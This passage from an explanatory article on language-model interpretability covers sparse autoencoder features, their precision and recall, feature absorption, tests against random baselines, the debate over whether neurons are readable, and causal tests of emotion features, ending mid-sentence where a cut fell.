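This list is weak evidence that the feature makes GPT-2 write about anger, because the calculation skips all the model's layers and applies the final scoring step directly to the direction. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into activations and to score possible next tokens. For a feature this early, the list therefore mainly shows which tokens have initial activations similar to the feature's direction. "Disgust" scores about as high as "angry", so the direction may not be specific to anger even among words.

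The feature still suggests that GPT-2's vocabulary has a shared direction for words about anger, which later layers could combine with context. But the feature belongs in the first row of the table of things an anger feature could track. Evidence about angry characters or users would have to come from a later layer.

### Precision and recall

Two measures show how well a feature matches a concept. Precision is the share of the cases where the feature fires in which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the cases where the concept is present in which the feature fires:

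precision = correct firings / all firings

recall = correct firings / all cases of the concept

As an invented example, suppose people have read 10,000 forum posts and judged that 500 express anger. An SAE feature fires on 120 posts.

| | Expresses anger | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Feature is silent | 386 | 9,494 | 9,880 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

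The precision is 114/120, or 95 per cent, but the recall is 114/500, or about 23 per cent. Anyone who read only the posts where the feature fires would see anger almost every time and have no reason to suspect that it had missed 386 angry posts. Overall accuracy would also hide the problem, because the feature classifies about 96 per cent of the posts correctly, while a feature that never fired would classify about 95 per cent correctly.

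Recall also depends on what "anger" means. A feature that is poor at finding angry people could still be excellent at finding words for anger. Suppose that 118 of the posts contain such a word and that the feature fires on all of them. Its recall for anger words is then 100 per cent, and its precision is 118/120, or 98 per cent.

When a label is broader than its feature, the feature has low recall for what the label names. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites an example from Bills and colleagues, who found a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score, even though it predicted many activations that never happened along with the real ones.

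Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts make such labels look better than they are. Suppose a label fits 90 per cent of the excerpts that activate a feature and 5 per cent of those that don't. In a test with 100 of each, the label is right for 185 of the 200 excerpts. But in a million excerpts from ordinary text, only 100 might activate a rare feature. The label would then fit 90 of those and about 50,000 others.

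Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured something close to recall, without using labels, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave 15 excerpts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, asked it for 10 similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

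To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate their features with real excerpts that had activated them, and asked people to judge them blind. The judges called 79 per cent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real excerpts, so bad imitation does not explain most of the failures.

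About 94 per cent of the well-labelled features fired on more than half of their new texts, so most of them respond to text like their own examples. However, Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing when they cut the text down to ten tokens on either side. They would probably have left out an anger feature that depends on the plot of a story. The test also can't show that a feature covers a whole concept. If all 15 examples contain the word "furious", the new texts probably will too, and the feature could score perfectly even if it never fires on anger expressed without that word.

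### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified one cause of low recall. They tested whether SAE features respond to the first letter of a word, which a computer can check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word. Then they looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe. Most letters had an obvious match, but the features never performed as well as the probes.

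In one SAE, a feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A second feature, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction aligned about a fifth as much with the probe's direction for S as the main S feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

The model used this contribution. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model became much less confident about the correct letter. Ablating the feature had no significant effect if they first removed the part of it that pointed along the probe's direction. The "short" feature was supplying information about the letter that the S feature would normally supply, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

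Training rewards absorption whenever a narrow concept always comes with a broad one. Let p be the direction of the broad concept and c that of the narrow one, both of length 1 and at right angles. A text with only the broad concept has the activation p, and a text with both has p + c. An SAE could learn p and c as separate features. Alternatively, it could give the narrow feature the direction p + c and change the broad feature's encoder row to p − c. On a text with both concepts, the broad feature then gets

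(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

| Text | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| broad concept only | broad 1, narrow 0 | broad 1, narrow 0 |
| both concepts | broad 1, narrow 1 | broad 0, narrow 1 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption needs only one active feature for the second text. The L1 penalty on that text falls from 2 to 1, or to √2 ≈ 1.41 if the SAE keeps every direction at length 1. Since absorption lowers the penalty without adding reconstruction error, an SAE with a lower loss can be worse at representing the broad concept.

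Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Some absorption also occurred when the link was imperfect. When the narrow concept appeared without the broad one 5 per cent of the time, the broad feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on texts with both.

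The team measured absorption in language models by counting the words for which the probe correctly identified the first letter, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and ablation showed that one other feature had a far larger effect than the rest. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe gets right. In a hypothetical example, 50 such cases among 1,000 correctly identified words would give a rate of 5 per cent.

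The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate varied widely between letters and was higher in larger and sparser SAEs. The method probably undercounts, because it ignores cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the information about the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaces ablation with a measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. This measure works at any layer but doesn't directly show that the model uses the contribution.

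*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form of absorption, in which the broad feature still fires but weakens as the narrow one strengthens. The study also tested Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct activations with small parts of the dictionary as well as the whole, so their first features tend to be broad. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still had the soft form.

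Protecting the broad feature can also stop the narrow one from firing. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses an idealised Matryoshka SAE whose first feature already represents the broad concept. Suppose each additional active feature adds a penalty of λ to the loss, and the part of the activation specific to the narrow concept has strength α. Firing the narrow feature reduces the squared error by α², so it lowers the total loss only if λ < α². With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the reduction is 0.09, which is less than the penalty, so the narrow feature stays off.

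Much of the evidence still comes from spelling tests. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an explicit hierarchy of features, uses the first-letter test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends that test to families of concepts. Emotions are harder to test because people can disagree about whether a text is angry, so a researcher can't always tell whether an inactive feature has failed to detect anger.

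### How an anger feature could miss road rage

Suppose a hypothetical dictionary has a broad feature for anger and a narrow one for road rage. Because road rage nearly always involves anger, training favors adding the anger direction to the road rage feature and keeping the anger feature silent when the road rage feature fires. The anger feature would still respond to family arguments and anger at bad referees, and the examples that activate it most strongly would all be about anger. But it might not fire at all on a story about a driver who chases another car and hammers on its window.

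The activation would still include the driver's anger, as part of the road rage feature's contribution, but a researcher who monitored only the anger feature would conclude that the model had not represented it. Ablating the anger feature would seem to confirm this, since setting a feature to zero changes nothing when it is already zero.

A probe for anger could reveal the mistake. If the probe gives a high reading on the story while the anger feature is inactive, the researcher can check which active features point partly in the probe's direction, and would find the road rage feature. The anger feature might instead activate weakly on the driver, because some text about road rage, such as a news report on road rage laws, doesn't describe anyone as angry. A researcher who counted only strong activations would still miss the driver's anger.

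## Are features found in the model or made by the training method?

A feature could fire on nearly all angry text and on little else, and still be a product of SAE training. Training has to fill a dictionary with thousands of directions that lower the reconstruction error, and some of these may look like concepts by chance. Researchers have tested for this by hiding known features in artificial data, replacing parts of the SAE or the language model with random numbers, and training the same SAE again from a different random start or on different text. In late 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme raised a more basic challenge, arguing that a model's own neurons are readable enough to study directly.

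### Recovering known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a sparsity budget of 20. These settings matched the data, which nobody can ensure with a real model.

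The team scored each SAE in two ways. The first score measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The second measures how well the SAE recovered the true directions. For each one, the team found the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary and took the dot product of the two, which is 1 for a perfect match.

In the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on every activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

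In the second setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the least common in about one in 300,000. This distribution is closer to the long tail of concepts in real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features those three recovered were among the most common.

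The frequencies help to explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. With this spread, an SAE that learns only the most common 8 per cent of features captures about 55 per cent of all activity, and it can cover some of the rest with directions that match no single feature. The most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent of the activity, yet TopK explained no more variance than the other designs, so the four SAEs would have looked equally good on reconstruction alone.

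This result fits the theory of atomic features' prediction that an SAE recovers common features first. But the theory's recovery principle guarantees recovery only for dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible. With the right 3,200 directions and the right choice among them, an SAE could have left far less than 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. Ordinary training may therefore fail to meet the principle's condition.

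The test may have been harder than real activations in one respect, because its features may have interfered more with one another. When 20 random directions share 100 dimensions, the other 19 disturb the reading along any one of them by about √(19/100) ≈ 0.44, compared with a typical strength of 1. For 160 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the same formula gives √(159/2,304) ≈ 0.26. The test was also easier in one respect, because the artificial features occurred independently, while real concepts such as anger and swearing often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such correlations would only make recovery more difficult.

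### Dictionaries with random parts

The same team then tested SAEs on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens and compared them with three baselines, in which they restricted one part of the SAE to random values. If the usual tests show that an SAE has learned the model's features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines.

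| Dictionary | Random part | What training can change | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Causal editing (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | everything | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | each direction's starting point | when features fire, and their directions within a limit | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen Decoder | each direction | when features fire | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
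| Frozen Encoder | the encoder rows | firing thresholds and directions | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In the paper's main results, the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a probe, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the close scores on interpretability and editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, a baseline whose directions are only partly random.

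A Soft-Frozen direction must keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its random starting point r. At the limit, training can turn it into

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to r. In 2,304 dimensions, a random r is almost at right angles to the anger direction, whatever that is. Training can therefore point u along anger, and the finished feature will have a dot product of about 0.6 with it. Among 73,728 completely random directions, even the closest would typically reach only about 0.1. A Soft-Frozen SAE can thus learn a good deal about anger, and its success says little about what a random dictionary can do.

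Korznikov and colleagues included this baseline because they had noticed that the rapid drop in an SAE's loss ends early in training, while the SAE's directions are still near their starting points. They suspected that training makes small adjustments to random directions without changing much of what the features mean. The Soft-Frozen results are consistent with this idea, though the team doesn't claim to have confirmed it.

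The interpretability test also favours the two baselines with restricted decoders. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 passages that activated it strongly. A second copy then used the description to tell 50 activating passages from 50 random ones, so guessing would score 0.5. The test measures only when a feature activates, which both of these baselines are free to learn. The Frozen Encoder is the better check, because random encoder rows and a learned threshold determine when its features activate. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7.

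In the probing test, Korznikov and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the single feature that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Even a completely random set of directions did well. With a sparsity budget of 225, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, and the Frozen Encoder scored 0.65. They point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any given concept by chance. The trained SAE's score is also unimpressive, since guessing gives 0.5.

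The causal editing test measures whether a researcher can change one fact without changing others. The researcher replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored about 0.23 above that, and the fully frozen baselines scored 0.07 to 0.13 above it. This difference is substantial, as is the one in reconstruction, where the fully frozen baselines left almost three times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained SAE.

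The experiments show that several popular tests cannot distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. This does not show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests. One feature in the baselines responded to "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", so a readable emotional label is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own direction for that emotion. Someone with a candidate anger feature could train a fully frozen SAE on the same activations and check whether its best anger feature detects and steers anger equally well.

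### SAEs on untrained language models

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and had a language model label the features. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for features from the trained models, and the SAEs reconstructed activations about as well. Yet a random model has learned nothing, so its activations cannot contain a concept of anger.

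A model with random weights still turns each token into its own list of numbers, which the residual stream carries from layer to layer. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for the token "anger", and a label such as "the word anger" will predict very accurately when it fires. GPT-2 Small has a similar anger feature, which responds to the word regardless of context and could have a close equivalent in an untrained model.

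One reply to this result is that the features differ even if their scores don't, as Bricken and colleagues found with their shuffled model. In a later version of their paper, Heap and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely compare SAEs with random models and measure how abstract the features are. For anger, an informative test would use stories in which a woman tears up a letter or a man slams a door. There is no reason to expect an untrained model to give those stories similar activations, so a feature that fires on both would have to come from something the model learned.

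### Training again from a different random start

If SAEs find features that already exist in the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. They found that features also varied with the seed in three language models and several SAE designs, though TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty did. They concluded that an SAE's features are best seen as a useful way of dividing up activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

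The other 70 per cent may also be real features. Suppose a model had 437,000 features, all real, and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them. Two SAEs would then share only about 30 per cent of their features. But this explanation fits poorly with the theory of atomic features, in which SAEs tend to find the most common features and so should mostly find the same ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg accept that different seeds produce different features, and argue that the theory is compatible with a shared core of common features plus others that vary.

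Xiangchen Song and colleagues (2025) later reported more favourable results. They argued that researchers should treat consistency between training runs as a basic requirement for SAEs. To measure it, they paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the directions in each pair as similar as possible, and averaged the similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations reached an average of 0.80 with suitable design choices. More consistent features also tended to have more similar descriptions.

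An average of 0.80 can hide large differences between features. If 60 per cent of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but 40 per cent of the features would have no close match. The average therefore doesn't directly contradict the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found, which is the share of features that matched, measured on different models and dictionaries. For someone studying anger, whether the anger feature itself reappears matters more than either number. Checking this is simple but takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a second SAE and looking for the feature there.

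Finding the same feature in every run rules out an accident of the starting weights, but the feature could still come from a bias in the training method that all the runs share. Feature absorption, for example, lowers the training loss, so SAEs with different seeds may all learn an anger feature that doesn't activate on text about road rage.

### Training on different text

In a harder test, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different bodies of text, using embeddings from two large models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the features matched across pairs of SAEs. Their theory predicts a partial match, because two SAEs should share the concepts that are common in both training texts.

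For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. These directions depend heavily on the mixture of texts. In a collection mostly about sport and politics, the first direction might separate those two subjects, which would be of little use for describing recipes. For most pairs of texts, none of the PCA directions matched, and the most that matched for any pair was 15 per cent. Using the same embedding model therefore doesn't by itself explain the overlap between SAEs.

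The shared features may come from the text rather than from what the models learned. All five bodies of text consist of language, so even SAEs trained on an untrained model's activations might share many features for common words. A comparison with random models, like that of Heap and colleagues, would separate the structure the embedding models learned from the structure already in the text. These tests also used embeddings, so the amount of agreement may differ for residual-stream activations.

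### Why a rare concept may get no feature

An SAE's training text can also decide whether it has an anger feature at all. Adding a feature for a concept lowers the average squared error by roughly

share of tokens with the concept × (strength of the concept)²

Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature in its dictionary. In a collection of mostly program code and encyclopaedia articles, anger appears on 2 tokens in 10,000 with a strength of 5, so a feature for it would reduce the squared reconstruction error by 0.0002 × 25 = 0.005 per token. A closing-bracket concept appears on one token in 100 with a strength of 1, so a feature for it would reduce the error by 0.01 and would be chosen instead. In a collection of customer complaints, anger might appear on one token in 50 with the same strength, and a feature for it would reduce the error by 0.5.

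Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't help the SAE learn a rare concept, because the concept would still appear on the same share of tokens. A concept that appears on one token in 300,000 occurs about 1,700 times in 500 million tokens. That gives the SAE plenty of examples to learn from, but it can reduce its error more by using a feature for something else.

The language model is the same in both cases. It learned from far more text than the SAE did, and it may have a clear direction for anger that the SAE leaves in the reconstruction error or spreads over several other features. Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024) similarly found that SAEs trained on general web text poorly captured the direction a chat model used to refuse harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations with chatbots did much better. A missing anger feature is thus weak evidence that the model has no representation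 of anger, especially if the SAE's training text contained few examples of anger.

### The argument that neurons are already readable

In an October 2023 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

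*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread such examples. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, earlier helped publish some of the best-known evidence for superposition. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and cars. In another well-known example, a model seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs, so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

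Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the model's architecture, made worse by weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars. If emotions follow the same pattern, a small model might have one neuron for negative feeling in general, and a large model might have several for different kinds of anger.

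For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

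Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards it as orderly, but someone who saw only the final list of activating texts might call the neuron polysemantic. The difference also depends on whether weak activations count, since a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with these choices and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

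### Measurements of neurons

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

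The team traced which earlier parts of the model activated each neuron and which later parts used its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these roles and found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered much more than the rest. Some neurons were polysemantic, but they had only a few roles.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a third test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair.

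The third test is the most demanding because it checks whether the description captures what the model relies on the neuron for. The 95 per cent figure is less informative because most ordinary text doesn't activate a given neuron, so even a low rate of false matches produces many of them. Similar scores for SAE labels have the same limitation.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons by their outputs. An MLP neuron adds its activation value times a fixed direction to the residual stream, just as an SAE feature adds its value times a direction to the reconstruction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. An automatic description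 of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A search for anger neurons should therefore examine the directions that neurons add as well as the texts that activate them. The texts that activate a neuron might seem unrelated even though the neuron always makes angry words more likely.

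Goodfire's work also had a precedent in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and used neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output. If researchers can explain a particular answer with about as few neurons as features, SAEs lose one practical advantage.

### Replies to the case for neurons

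*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether Goodfire's figure for sparsity holds in other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token when allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep many more.

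| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, while the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs describe a layer with 10 to 150 active features. The comparison is rough, since SAEs also lose information and do not hold the loss to the same limit. Still, it suggests that even if every neuron has a clear description, a full account of one token would be far too long for a person to read. Tracing a single answer is easier because most of those neurons may have little to do with it.

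The group also questioned how well Goodfire's model represents others. Goodfire left out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 per cent, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The group hadn't run this check on Goodfire's model, and warned that its router may work differently. The group had measured only how many neurons matter, and planned to test next whether each has one main job.

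Another objection is that the texts used to interpret a model may be too narrow. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that a good explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary prose might have a different one in these texts, and so might an SAE feature labeled from ordinary text.

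According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, other researchers were blunter. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. The companion paper partly addresses Potts's complaint by testing descriptions through prediction and intervention. Hilton's complaint is about how much remains to be done, and describing neurons one by one doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

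### Superposition in the residual stream

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. Superposition could explain neurons poorly and still describe other parts of the model well, so readable neurons would not prove it wrong.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models at or near full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If both had it, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream.

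Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 458,752. They all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or one dimension for every 112 neurons, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Unless very many neurons write the same few things, a reading along any one neuron's direction will pick up contributions from others. A researcher could therefore have a good description of every neuron and still need a method for working out which concepts are present in the residual stream at a given token.

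Most of the SAEs discussed so far work on the residual stream, so they would still serve much of their purpose if neurons were readable. Readable neurons would matter more for SAEs trained on MLP activations, such as those of Bricken and colleagues, because the neurons are an obvious alternative there. They would also help check residual-stream features. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies in certain contexts, and the direction it adds is part of the model before anyone trains an SAE. If an SAE's anger feature points the same way as the directions that several neurons add when they fire on angry text, the agreement would be hard to attribute to SAE training. If no neuron or attention block writes in a similar direction, the feature may be a combination that suits the SAE but that the model never handles as a unit.

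## Do emotion features change what the model says?

A feature can fire on angry text in every training run and still have no effect on the model's output. Stories about anger often involve shouting, for example, so a feature for shouting would fire on many of them even if later layers never used it to infer that a character is angry. Researchers have to change a feature's value to find out whether the model uses it.

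### Ablation, patching and steering

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, use one formula for several kinds of intervention. If x is the activation, a the feature's current value, d its direction and t the value the researcher wants it to have, the new activation is

x′ = x + (t − a)d

The three common tests use different values of t:

| Test | Value of t | New activation | Question |
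|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | x − ad | Does the model need the feature to give its answer? |
| Activation patching | aₛ, the feature's value on another text | x + (aₛ − a)d | Can the feature carry an answer over from one text to another? |
| Steering | a + s | x + sd | Does a stronger or weaker feature change the output? |

In the worked example from the first section, x was (3.2, 3.6, 2.0) and the anger feature had a value of 4.8. Suppose the feature has a value of 1.0 on a slightly irritable text. Patching in that value gives x + (1.0 − 4.8) × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.92, 0.56, 2.0), which keeps a little of the anger that ablation would remove completely. The researcher then compares the model's logits with those from an unchanged run. Logits are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.

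The comparison has to separate the feature's effect from the SAE's errors. If a researcher replaced x with a reconstruction that lacked the anger feature, the output would change partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, add the difference between the two reconstructions to the original activation, which is equivalent to the formula above.

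Researchers also need to test the effect of changing other features, since removing almost any feature might do some damage. Hoang and colleagues ablated nine features that were nearly always active while Gemma 2 2B matched words to labels, and accuracy fell from 100 to 18 per cent. Ablating nine other features of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 94 per cent on average.

Ablation can miss a feature's role if other features make up for its absence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B connected with philosophy, wonder and disclaimers about being an AI. Suppressing any one left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced sentences full of placeholder words in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the activations by the same amount in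 random directions. Ablation also does nothing to a feature that is already inactive, even if steering with it would work, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows in a toy model.

Strengthening a feature can have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen strengthened the disclaimer feature far enough, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5 per cent to zero. At a moderate strength, a contemplative voice replaced the disclaimers, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A feature's effect can also depend on the prompt. When Hoang and colleagues ablated the same feature in many contexts, the logits rarely moved in a consistent direction.

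### Features that predict wrong answers without causing them

Patel and colleagues found features that are associated with a behaviour but have almost no effect on it. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B and looked for features that were more active when the model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. They ablated the strongest of these features one at a time, 137 in Llama and 195 in Gemma. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.03 percentage points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma. By contrast, ablating one feature associated with uncertainty lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 points.

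The activations of these inert features also differed on average between right and wrong answers, but a classifier trained on them did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The team tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to luck. Ablation might also be the wrong test, because removing a feature that signals a wrong answer does not give the model the right one.

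Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide a stronger example, with better predictors. Classifiers that combined up to 1,000 features could tell wrong answers from right ones in two Gemma 3 models, with an average AUROC of 0.715. The team then selected promising features, excluding those that mainly reflected the format of the question, and changed them one at a time. Changing them in the question or the answer options corrected 0.19 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for randomly chosen active features. The features therefore had a very small influence, and its direction could change with the prompt format or the order of the answers.

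Even a large effect may not be the one the researcher wanted. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an attempt to improve a model's judgement about when to refuse a question. Ablating 200 chosen features had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones, but checking the answers with a second model showed that the first was making more things up. On subjects it knew, its wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and its correct ones fell from 8 per cent to zero.

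### Finding the features behind an emotion label

*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind for emotions. It covers two Gemma 2 models, four Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which have public SAEs for every layer. The data were 9,870 texts from four collections in which the writers had reported their own emotions.

The team put each text into a prompt ending with "the emotion implied is:" and compared the model's logits for the words "anger", "joy", "sadness", "fear", "surprise" and "disgust". They recorded the SAE features at the prompt's last token, because the model predicts the next word from there, and then narrowed the features down in several steps.

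They first discarded features that fired on less than 1 per cent of the texts. For each emotion, they kept the 10 per cent of features with the highest average activation on texts with that label. This selection depends only on when a feature fires, so they then ablated each remaining feature and measured how much the logit for each emotion changed.

Some features affected all six emotions about equally. These may help the model answer the question without favouring any particular answer. To separate them from features for particular emotions, the team converted each feature's effects into shares. If wₑ is its effect on the logit for emotion e, then

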